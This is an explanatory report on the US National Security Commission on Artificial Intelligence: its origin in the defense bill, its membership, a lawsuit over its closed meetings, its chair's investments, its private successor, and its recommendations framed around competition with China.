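# How national-security commissions shaped American AI policy

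## Congressional commissions, defense bills and the origin of the AI commission

The United States Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the AI commission) in August 2018 as a temporary advisory body to study what AI meant for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Before it closed in October 2021, it told the government that the country was in a contest with China over AI and should organize to win. Other bodies then took up the theme, including a private organization that Schmidt founded and an older standing commission on China. Over the same years, AI safety grew from a specialist worry into a subject with its own federal institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. People who follow American AI policy disagree about how much one of these histories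 explains the other.

### What a congressional commission is

No law defines "congressional commission." The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research office, offers a working definition. It describes a commission as an independent, temporary body of several members that Congress establishes to advise or commemorate. Legislators appoint at least some of the members, and the commission reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress has set up more than 170 commissions since 1989. A few plan anniversaries, but most study a policy problem or investigate an event, as the commission on the September 11 attacks did. A national-security commission does this second kind of work on a security question.

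Party leaders and committee heads in the House and Senate usually choose a commission's members, though the founding law may let the president or cabinet secretaries appoint some. They tend to be subject experts, former officials or other public figures. Most are unpaid apart from travel costs.

Congress has good reasons to refer a question to an outside commission. The commission's members may know the subject better than legislators and their staffs do, and they can study it for a year or two. A bipartisan panel's findings are harder to dismiss as one party's program. A commission can also work on a subject, such as AI, that falls under no single committee's jurisdiction. And sometimes legislators want to limit their own control over a decision. Between 1988 and 2005, Congress set up five commissions to decide which military bases to close, a task on which every member had a local base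 to protect. Each commission drew up one list, which took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list.

Unlike the base-closure commissions, an ordinary commission can only make recommendations, and Congress has no duty to respond. Critics also say that legislators use commissions to look busy while avoiding decisions, and that the appointees aren't accountable to voters and may have their own agendas. The concern about agendas has some force for the AI commission, which dealt with a commercial technology and was chaired by a former Google chief executive.

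### Why the defense bill carries so much else

Creating a commission requires a bill, as does enacting its proposals. The AI commission's origin shows why a separate bill is seldom used to create one. In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging military threats, introduced a bill to set up the commission. According to ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), a record of the bill's progress, House leaders referred it to the Armed Services Committee and to the committees on education, foreign affairs and science, among others. It went no further. Senators Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a Senate version in May, which died in the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence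 Act of 2018* (2018).

Stefanik had planned for this. She told reporters in March that she expected to put the measure into the National Defense Authorization Act (the defense bill), the yearly law that sets defense policy, according to Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?* (2018). Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row for which Congress enacted a defense bill, and that year's act ran to 794 pages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill gives its reliable passage as part of the reason legislators so often attach measures that belong to other committees.

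The procedure also helps small provisions become law. According to the service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's passage, the House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version in the spring, after the president's budget request. Each house debates and amends its version, and negotiators from both then settle the differences in a single text, which neither house can amend further. A small provision that survives to this point becomes law unless members are willing to vote down the whole defense bill over it. In the House, a committee with a claim on a provision can also send a letter waiving its right to review it, so a measure that might have sat in five committees can proceed without waiting for them.

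### From recommendation to effect

A program included in the defense bill still needs separate funding. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the two steps Congress uses to make spending decisions. An authorization, such as the defense bill, gives an agency the legal authority to run a program and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation provides the money by permitting the agency to commit funds from the Treasury. Separate committees write the appropriations, and they may provide the full sum, part of it or nothing.

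Suppose a commission proposes a federal laboratory to test AI systems for dangerous faults, at $100 million a year. In the next defense bill, Congress creates the laboratory and authorizes $80 million for it. The appropriators, who have other programs to fund, provide $20 million. The agency in charge struggles to hire engineers and spends $15 million in the first year. This is a success if measured by recommendations that became law, but the agency spent only 15 percent of what the commission asked for. Both measures are right, and much of the argument over what the commissions achieved comes from people using different ones.

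The steps do not always come in this order. A president or department head can carry out some recommendations without a new law. A program can also receive money before Congress as a whole has approved it. In June 2018 the Pentagon asked to shift $70 million from other purposes to start a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office to coordinate its AI work. According to *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018), only the appropriations committees had to agree to such a request, although the Pentagon estimated that the center could cost up to $1.75 billion over seven years.

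### China's plan and the quarrel at Google

The military had used AI for decades, in logistics software for example, but AI was far from a strategic priority before 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025). In April 2017 the Defense Department set up Project Maven, a team to speed up its use of machine learning. The team's best-known task was sorting video from drones, which collected far more than human analysts could watch.

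Three months later, on July 20, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, gives three dated goals. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 it was to lead the world in some AI technologies. By 2030 it was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion renminbi. The drafters called AI a new focus of international competition and acknowledged China's weaknesses, including in high-end chips and original research. They also wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way, and aimed to be able to assess and control its security by 2025.

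The translators of China's AI plan disagreed about how to read it. In the brief published alongside the translation, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers argued that the plan looked more like a wish list with many bureaucratic contributors than a moonshot. He thought it was aimed mostly at domestic problems such as health costs and city traffic, and that it was a mistake to read it simply as a bid for world domination. In the same brief, Elsa Kania put more weight on the detailed research agenda, the funding and the plan to share advances between civilian and military users, and thought China might surpass the United States.

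The competitive reading of China's plan prevailed in Washington, which now had a named rival with a published deadline. Less than two months after the plan came out, Vladimir Putin remarked that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". In January 2018 the US National Defense Strategy listed AI among the technologies needed to win future wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) opens with this sequence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 article from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, dates American fear of losing an AI race to the Chinese plan. That date is about right for the fear but too late for the military effort, since Project Maven was already running.

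The Pentagon had more immediate trouble with an American company, Google, which was working on Project Maven under contract. Some Google employees resigned over the project in 2018. Cassano reports that many of the objectors wanted people rather than computers to categorize drone images, because the results could determine where lethal strikes landed. Others opposed any work for the Defense Department. Google announced it would not renew the contract. Congress still gave Project Maven all the funding the Pentagon had requested, raising it to $93.1 million in the fiscal 2019 defense bill from $16 million the year before.

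Money could not solve the underlying problem, which was that private firms had the skills. "We need to go out and buy it from the private sector," Theodore Johnson, a retired Navy commander, told Cassano. A commission that brought together technology executives and former defense officials was therefore useful for more than its advice, though it would be a stretch to say the Google dispute caused its creation. Stefanik's stated reasons for it were American leadership in AI and national security.

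### The founding mandate

The Federal Times' *New bill would prepare US for artificial intelligence threat* (2018) reported that her bill came as officials grew more worried about the Chinese government's push on AI. The bill also called for a review of ethics and the law of armed conflict. Cortez Masto raised both concerns when discussing the Senate version, saying the commission would help "ensure we stay ahead of countries like China" while "building guardrails" for responsible use by the government.

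House and Senate negotiators included the commission in their agreed text of the defense bill on July 23, 2018, and President Trump signed the act on August 13 at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district, according to the American Institute of Physics. Section 1051 provided for 15 members, appointed by the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and senior members of congressional committees. The act authorized $10 million for the work and set an end date of October 2020, which Congress later extended by a year.

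The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) quotes the commission's task, which was to find ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies in order "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". It then lists the topics Congress told the commission to examine, starting with national competitiveness and then the means of keeping a technological advantage. The list also includes research investment, the workforce and data standards. Two entries concern possible harms: "potential risks of military use" and "ethical concerns". A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), adds that the item on military risk also covered international law.

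The mandate included risk from the start, but Congress asked specifically about armed forces' use of AI and whether such use was lawful and ethical. The commission's list of topics does not include the words "safety" or "alignment", and no topic plainly covers a private company losing control of a system it has built. The closest is the last topic, how AI might evolve, which left the commissioners free to consider that risk if they chose.

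In 2018, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center promised a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", a phrase that CNAS (2018), the defense think tank Center for a New American Security, quoted with approval. Another section of the same defense bill gave a firmer instruction than a request to study ethics. It told the Defense Department to name a senior official for AI, whose duties included helping to write ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018).

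### Framing, safety and alignment

A framing is a choice about what kind of problem something mainly is, and it affects which questions people ask about a proposal. A competition-first framing treats AI policy mainly as a contest with a rival state, so officials judge a measure by whether it helps the United States lead. Officials who think this way are not necessarily against caution. They may favor the testing laboratory in the earlier example because soldiers will not use equipment they distrust, or oppose it because testing takes time.

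AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. An accident could be image software mistaking a farm truck for a missile launcher, and misuse could be a criminal getting a chatbot's help with a cyberattack. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Ethics overlaps with both but also covers whether a system should be given a task at all, even if it would work exactly as intended. The Google employees who did not want to take part in military work raised this kind of ethical objection, which better alignment would not have resolved.

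The Transformer article argues that the competition-first framing harmed safety in American policy by crowding out other policy and undermining cooperation with China on shared dangers. If this is right, there should be cases where officials dropped, weakened or underfunded safety measures, with competition as their stated or actual reason. The absence of safety measures alone would be weaker evidence, because Congress fails to pass most bills.

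The framing may also have helped some safety measures become law. Cortez Masto's guardrails were enacted only as a topic for study, in a bill meant to keep the country ahead of China. The stand-alone version did not advance. Evidence for this effect would be a safety provision that passed because it was part of a defense bill, or because its sponsors could present it as a way to win.

Other causes may instead have decided the outcome, such as elections, tight budgets, company lobbying or the speed of the technology. An article in Transformer supplies some of the best evidence for this view, although it argues something different. It recounts how Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Facebook had so much to lose from regulation that it would have fought it with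 any argument available. The article also describes how the Biden and Trump administrations both believed in a race with China but drew nearly opposite policies from that belief. The shared belief cannot by itself explain the difference in policy, though it may have made some choices easier to defend and helped one safety measure while hurting another.

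## Who sat on the AI commission and what its members did next

Congress chose twelve of the AI commission's fifteen members. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six committees picked one member apiece. These were the House and Senate committees that cover the armed services, intelligence and commerce. The defense secretary picked two members, and the commerce secretary picked one. The judiciary committees, which handle much of the law on civil liberties, did not choose any members.

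The table sorts the members by the post they held at the time. The nominations come from NSCAI's list of commissioners, and most of the posts come from the biographies in *Appendix F* of its final report.

| Background | Commissioner | Post at the time | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies (6) | Eric Schmidt, chair | Co-founder of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture; adviser to Google's parent company until 2020 | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
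| | Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| | Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| | Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| | Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| | Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
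| Defense and intelligence (3) | Robert Work, vice chair | Defense consultant; former deputy secretary of defense | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| | Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups on behalf of US intelligence agencies | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| | Katharina McFarland | Chair of a National Academies board on Army research; former assistant secretary of defense | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
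| Academia and research (5) | Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| | Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| | José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| | William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
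| | Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Other public office (1) | Mignon Clyburn | Consultant; former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |

Several members could go in a different group. Louie had been In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, and Matheny had run the research agency that serves the intelligence services. If both count as intelligence people, that group and the technology group have five members each. Government and industry backgrounds also overlapped. McFarland, a former Pentagon procurement chief, was a director of the contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile business.

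Schmidt, usually described as a former Google chief executive, remained a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2020, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. Moore was running Google's cloud AI division. So two of the fifteen commissioners were working for Alphabet when the commission first met in March 2019, less than a year after Google decided to leave Project Maven.

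None of the fifteen commissioners worked for a civil-liberties group, and none was a full-time AI safety researcher. Clyburn had the closest ties to civil-liberties work. She held a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, which fund rights work, and had spent years at the communications commission on unequal access to technology. Horvitz came closest to being a safety researcher, since much of his research dealt with how AI systems cope with real-world complications. Safety research was a small field in 2018, and a committee chair looking for a national-security expert could easily have missed it. The lack of a civil-liberties member is harder to excuse, because such groups were well known in Washington. One of them wrote to the commissioners in February 2019, a month before their first meeting.

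### The staff

Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, ran the commission day to day. He had joined the Defense Department in 2010, held senior jobs under then-Deputy Secretary Work, and served as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, according to SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*, a biography from the organization he now heads. He then spent time at National Defense University on loan from the Pentagon. There he organized an AI seminar for rising military and civilian leaders, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*. Bajraktari's chief of staff at the commission, Michael Gable, had been director of operations at the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt also chaired. The commission's two most senior staff had therefore already worked with its chair or vice chair.

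NSCAI's *Staff List* names 44 people, not counting 23 interns, and 29 of the 44 worked on research and analysis. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* thanks government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. The research staff included an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. Rama Elluru, who worked on responsible AI and intellectual property, came from the Patent and Trademark Office, where she was an administrative judge. Staff like these know how their agencies work and what those agencies could realistically adopt. They also expect to return, which gives them some reason to avoid proposals their home agency would hate.

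The commission drew on a wider range of opinion through about 60 outside contributors, who had no vote. One was Elsa Kania, who had taken China's 2017 AI plan more seriously than her fellow translator Rogier Creemers had. Another was Jeffrey Ding, then an Oxford graduate student, who translated Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter and complained there about AI hype. Two others, Paul Scharre and Heather Roff, had each written about the risks of autonomous weapons.

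### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, its working groups met dozens of times, and it heard more than 100 briefings. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group that had written to the commissioners before they first met, none of the meetings were open to the public.

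EPIC asked the Defense Department in February 2019 for the commission's records, advance notice of its meetings and access to them. In September it made a similar request to the commission. When neither complied, it sued the commission, Schmidt and the department on September 27 in the federal district court in Washington. The case concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records of a federal agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels that advise the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available.

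Judge Trevor McFadden denied EPIC's request for a preliminary order in October 2019, but on December 3 he ruled that the commission was an "agency" and had to answer requests for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The law that created the commission had described it as "an independent establishment of the Federal Government" within the executive branch, which is close to the Freedom of Information Act's definition of an agency.

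The commission next argued that no body could be subject to both laws at once. McFadden rejected this on June 1, 2020, calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting". The information act required the commission to produce existing records on request, while the committee act required it to report on its activities as they happened. He ordered the commission to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public, and keep making its records available.

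Both rulings had practical effects, but the effects came late. The commission gave EPIC 105 pages in January 2020 and made thirteen more releases by the end of February 2021, thousands of pages in all. It also held a series of public meetings before approving its final report on March 1, 2021. By the time of the June ruling, though, it had already sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations, so outsiders could watch only the last part of its work. They could also comment on drafts, and EPIC used its comments to ask for "express, binding limits on the use of AI" but did not get them.

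The released emails are the best evidence of how the commission dealt with Congress. In a batch from spring 2019 that EPIC (2020) obtained, commissioners and staff discussed legislation months before publishing any findings. Five weeks after the first meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, sent Schmidt a draft bill to put $100 billion over five years into research on ten kinds of technology, with AI listed first. Schmidt asked the staff to draft a reply and suggested helping the senator's office with its priorities. In May, Matheny told his fellow commissioners about a $2.2 billion AI research bill that two senators were about to introduce. Schmidt replied that perhaps they should offer "a strong statement of support".

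Schumer's summary of his bill already warned that whichever country won the race in key technologies would be "the superpower of the future". This matters for judging what the commission changed, because at least one of the most powerful people it advised was thinking about AI as a race before it gave him any advice.

The commission's staff proposed holding "AI 101" sessions for House and Senate aides on June 28, 2019, followed by a briefing titled "China 2040" for senior national security aides in a classified room. The sessions for aides went ahead, and Schmidt and Work wrote afterward to thank the Senate leaders' staff, whom they called "our most important customer". In a May 1 email, Schmidt sent colleagues links to AI ethics guidelines from the European Union, Japan and Australia, and wrote that he assumed they were following such programs. The government blacked out much of the substance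 of the commission's emails, so they are better evidence of whom the commission talked to than of what it thought.

In April 2019, Bajraktari asked for a five-month extension, to March 2021, so that there would be time to present the report to the administration that followed the 2020 election. The extension would go through the defense bill, and he warned that the committees were already drafting that year's text. Congress eventually extended the commission by a full year.

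### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022, a year after the commission closed, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. It also reported that nothing indicated he had broken ethics rules. A week later, the news site Protocol published an investigation of Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm Schmidt co-founded.

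Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat, drew on both stories in a December letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. She wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, and that some of those companies had won government work while he was chair. One was Rebellion Defense, which was among the firms the Air Force selected to compete for contracts to help build a battlefield data system. The $950 million often quoted for that award is the maximum it could be worth. Another was Duality Technologies, an encryption company whose contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was worth $14.5 million according to the Revolving Door Project. Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a freight logistics company that uses AI. He told the government about that stake, but the public did not learn of its connection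 to his advisory work until the CNBC story.

Warren's complaint was about the commission's advice. The commission called for a large increase in federal spending on AI, and some of the new money could reach companies that Schmidt, its chair, partly owned. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". The commission had no power to award contracts, and her letter does not identify any that Schmidt steered.

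Her complaint and CNBC's finding can both be right, because the law is narrow. The government treated commissioners as special government employees, who may not take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. A vote on one company's contract would plainly qualify. A recommendation to spend more on AI research is much harder to classify that way, even if the commissioner making it owns shares in dozens of AI companies. Warren wanted advisers to follow the same ethics laws as other federal employees. She also asked Austin whether the department had given Schmidt any waivers and whether anyone had advised him to sell the Beacon stake or step aside from related work.

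Schmidt's financial disclosure to the commission ran to 38 pages, while such forms usually reach a dozen at most, according to records EPIC won (EPIC, 2021). The length mostly shows that he was very rich. The more serious problem is that the government withheld the whole form, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a critical account by a lawyer at EPIC. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare his holdings with the commission's proposals while it was still writing them.

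Winters also points out that Google, Oracle and Amazon, which all had executives on the commission, regularly compete for defense contracts. Those executives had as direct an interest in government AI spending as Schmidt did. But their interest was public, and the officials who nominated them knew about it. Some conflict of this kind was unavoidable if Congress wanted advice from people who ran AI businesses. Publishing a list of each member's holdings would have been an easy safeguard.

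Another set of emails, about China, comes from *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, an April 2024 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures wrote to a research director at the commission, copying Bajraktari, to ask for suggestions of people Schmidt might meet about AI, "in a personal capacity", on a trip to China that November. The research director was "happy to help out". The employee then sent a list of tasks, including a one-page brief on interesting companies in Beijing.

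Federal ethics rules bar such officials from having subordinates do personal work on government time. The emails show that Schmidt's office asked and that a government employee agreed. The released copies hide the names of the people assigned to each task, so it is unclear whether commission staff did the work. The copies also don't include any recommendations the staff may have made. Schmidt left for Beijing two weeks after the commission's interim report tied AI to strategic competition with China. On the trip, he had dinner with Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor in Chinese AI, and met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI.

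The same investigation found that in 2019 a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Two years later, the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage on the competition Western investors faced. SCSP, the organization Schmidt founded after the commission, declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

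The Hillhouse stake is poor evidence that Schmidt played up the Chinese threat to make money, though it looks bad. American hostility toward Chinese AI would tend to lower the value of that stake, while American spending to stay ahead of China would tend to help his holdings at home, so he had financial reasons both to play up the threat and to play it down. His remarks to Fu Ying also fit the commission's public position, which was about competition, not war. Using government staff for a private trip, if it happened, would be the more ordinary and more serious fault.

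### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission had about six months left after delivering its final report. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commission planned to spend them getting specific proposals into the next defense bill (*NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Within days Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit that would continue the commission's work and extend it to other technologies. SCSP says its mission is to make recommendations "to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness".

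The name refers to the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for and Henry Kissinger directed. Kissinger, who had just written a book about AI with Schmidt and a third author, lent his name to the new version. Bajraktari said Kissinger and Schmidt liked the older project because of its "focus on a competitor".

SCSP is a program of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation that made the Hillhouse investment. Schmidt chairs SCSP and Bajraktari is its chief executive. The four people on its board of advisors are Work, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, the former White House official Nadia Schadlow, and Mac Thornberry, the retired congressman who nominated Schmidt to the commission.

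Winters called SCSP "a privatized version" of the commission, and the staff lists support that description. All five of the commission's executive staff and both of its legislative affairs directors moved to SCSP. SCSP's *Who We Are* and the commission's staff list share at least fourteen names, counting Bajraktari. The information and advisory committee acts that EPIC used against the commission apply only to government bodies, so SCSP can meet in private and withhold its emails. A judge ordered the commission to open its meetings in 2020, but eighteen months later the same people were doing much the same work at SCSP with no such duty.

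The program began with six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defense, the economy, society and future technology. In 2023 SCSP and the RAND Corporation, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon, ran war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. SCSP also hosts large conferences. Sharon Goldman (2025), a reporter for *Fortune*, described its AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025, where uniformed Army officers mixed with technology executives and politicians, and panelists discussed winning the "AI innovation race".

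SCSP, which exists to help the country compete, has a mixed record on regulation. Winters reports that an early post on its blog dismissed protective AI rules as "virtue signaling". In 2023, however, SCSP wrote a memo on options for a federal body to govern AI, and worked with a Johns Hopkins University laboratory on a method for identifying the uses of AI with the most serious consequences. Elluru, the former patent judge, works on AI governance at SCSP.

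Schmidt also had ways to influence policy outside the commission, so not everything he achieved in Washington should be credited to it. In 2020, while still chairing the commission, he formed a private group to develop technology policy toward China for the incoming Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). Winters cites *Politico*'s finding that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salaries of some staff in Biden's White House science office.

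### Where the others went

| Name | Role on the commission | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chair | Founder and chair, SCSP; chief executive, Relativity Space, a rocket company |
| Robert Work | Vice chair | Board of advisors, SCSP |
| Jason Matheny | Commissioner | Biden White House, then head of RAND |
| Andy Jassy | Commissioner | Chief executive, Amazon |
| Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore | Commissioners | Expert advisers to SCSP, current or former |
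| Yll Bajraktari | Executive director | President and chief executive, SCSP |
| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Chief operating officer, SCSP |
| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations | Chief of staff, SCSP |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director, SCSP |
| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy and communications | Vice president for communications, SCSP |

Seven of the fifteen commissioners, including Schmidt and Work, later had some role at SCSP. The other five were expert advisers, and their connection may be slight, because SCSP lists more than 80 current and former advisers. The staff moved together, unlike the commissioners. Of the commissioners, Matheny had the most direct route into government. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and had a part in its policy on advanced chips.

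Schmidt also chairs SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that began inside Alphabet, and in 2026 he founded a company to build AI data centers. He joined another temporary body created by Congress, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

His public views on AI risk have shifted since the commission closed. In December 2021 he argued against early regulation, saying "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and added that rules would slow Americans down while China pressed ahead. In 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month pause in developing more powerful models, saying it would "simply benefit China". In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued against a Manhattan Project-style government program to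 build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks (Fortune, 2025). It proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead, and warned that a race could backfire.

That is a change from 2021, though rivalry between states is still central to the argument. Schmidt's philanthropy also set up a $10 million program for AI safety research. By comparison, he and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies by 2022.

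## What the AI commission recommended and the argument behind it

The AI commission's main publications were an interim report in November 2019, three sets of recommendations during 2020 and a final report in March 2021. In NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the commissioners wrote that assessing such a changeable technology at one moment was "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle". Their central argument barely changed between the interim and final reports, but their proposals became far more detailed.

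### The interim report of November 2019

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) put the argument in two short sentences: "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." The commissioners then offered seven principles on which they thought most Americans could agree:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national-security priority.
2. The government urgently needs to adopt AI for defense and security.
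3. Company leaders and officials share responsibility for the country's welfare and security.
4. People still matter most, so the country must train talent and attract it from abroad.
5. Efforts to protect American technology must leave room for free inquiry.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American uses of AI must reflect American values, above all the rule of law.

The first two principles cover what the government should do, and most of the others set conditions on how. In the sixth, the commissioners took a side in a dispute between security officials and AI ethicists. They thought both groups wanted safe and reliable systems, but worried that "debate will paralyze AI development". They argued that failing to develop AI raised as many ethical problems as using it. On this view, delaying out of caution needs as much justification as going ahead.

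MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group* quoted a complaint that there was already "an enormous glut right now of high level principles".

The report's 27 preliminary judgments were more concrete, covering research, government use of AI, talent, the protection of technology and cooperation with allies. One was that agencies already had "the vast majority of the authorities" they needed to hire AI experts but were failing to use them, often because personnel offices were wary of risk. Here the commission was criticizing how agencies were managed, which a new law can do only so much to fix.

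### Three sets of recommendations in 2020

NSCAI published its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) in March because, it explained, holding the proposals for the final report would have meant missing a year of budget decisions. The president had just sent Congress his spending request, and legislators were starting on the bills for fiscal 2021. The commission asked Congress to double non-defense AI research money immediately, to $2 billion, and to try out a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers. It also wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the defense secretary. Recommendations that drew on intelligence about foreign threats went to Congress in a classified annex.

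The July set contained 35 recommendations, according to the government-technology news outlet MeriTalk. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reports that the commissioners voted on them at their first live-streamed meeting, held after the court ruled for EPIC. The most ambitious proposals in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) were about the workforce, including a digital service academy to train technologists for government careers and a reserve corps whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government part-time. The commission also set principles for export controls, the first of which was that controls cannot replace investment and innovation.

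NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, published in October 2020, made 66 more recommendations. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that their "one big idea" was that whoever won the AI competition would be in a position to win "a much larger game", because AI speeds up work in every other science. They called for a technology council in the White House.

By then the commission was lobbying for its proposals as well as studying AI. According to Defense One (2020), a news site on military affairs, Schmidt said the commission had made a targeted effort that year to get its proposals into the defense bill. He also said it had shared its work with "both political camps" before the November election.

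### The argument and its evidence

The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), and sent it to Congress and President Biden on March 1, 2021. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats and the government's use of AI. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers the economy, research and China. The commission argues in both parts that AI gives economic and military power to those who lead in it, that China could take the lead, and that the American government is not ready for either the threats or the competition. It concludes that the government must spend, recruit, reorganize and protect what the country has.

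**AI as a source of power.** The interim report's economic argument is that world leadership goes to the nation with the most productive economy, that a productive economy depends on innovation, and that innovation will depend on AI. Each claim is plausible, but the commissioners did not estimate in that passage how much AI would add to growth. Their military argument was that a machine that perceives and acts faster than a person has an advantage in missile defense or cyberwarfare. Their October 2020 letter cited an AI pilot that had beaten an experienced human in a simulated dogfight, and a test in which an AI-powered command system shot down a cruise missile. Both were demonstrations, and a year earlier NSCAI had acknowledged that national-security uses of AI "mostly reside in the realm of theory and possibility".

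The commissioners also appealed to history. The United States had twice used new technology to offset an opponent's strength, first with small battlefield nuclear weapons and then, from the 1970s, with guided weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. These examples are decent evidence that a technological lead can matter in war, but weaker evidence that it lasts. By the commission's own account, the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons, and rivals had caught up again by 2019.

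The urgency of the final report depends on how long an AI lead would last. In the executive summary, NSCAI stated as fact that AI advances "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". Yet it had observed in the interim report that the algorithms were public and the tools were spreading ever faster, which should help latecomers. The commissioners' best available reply was in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Schmidt and Work noted that the most advanced work needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data, which only a few large companies and powerful states might be able to afford. If that is right, the lasting advantage comes more from chips and money than from ideas, which fits the commission's later emphasis on hardware.

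This part of the argument was about systems that do particular tasks well. The commissioners defined AGI in 2019 but set it aside, saying that experts disagreed widely about when it might arrive and that the commission would concentrate on the "narrow" systems already in use.

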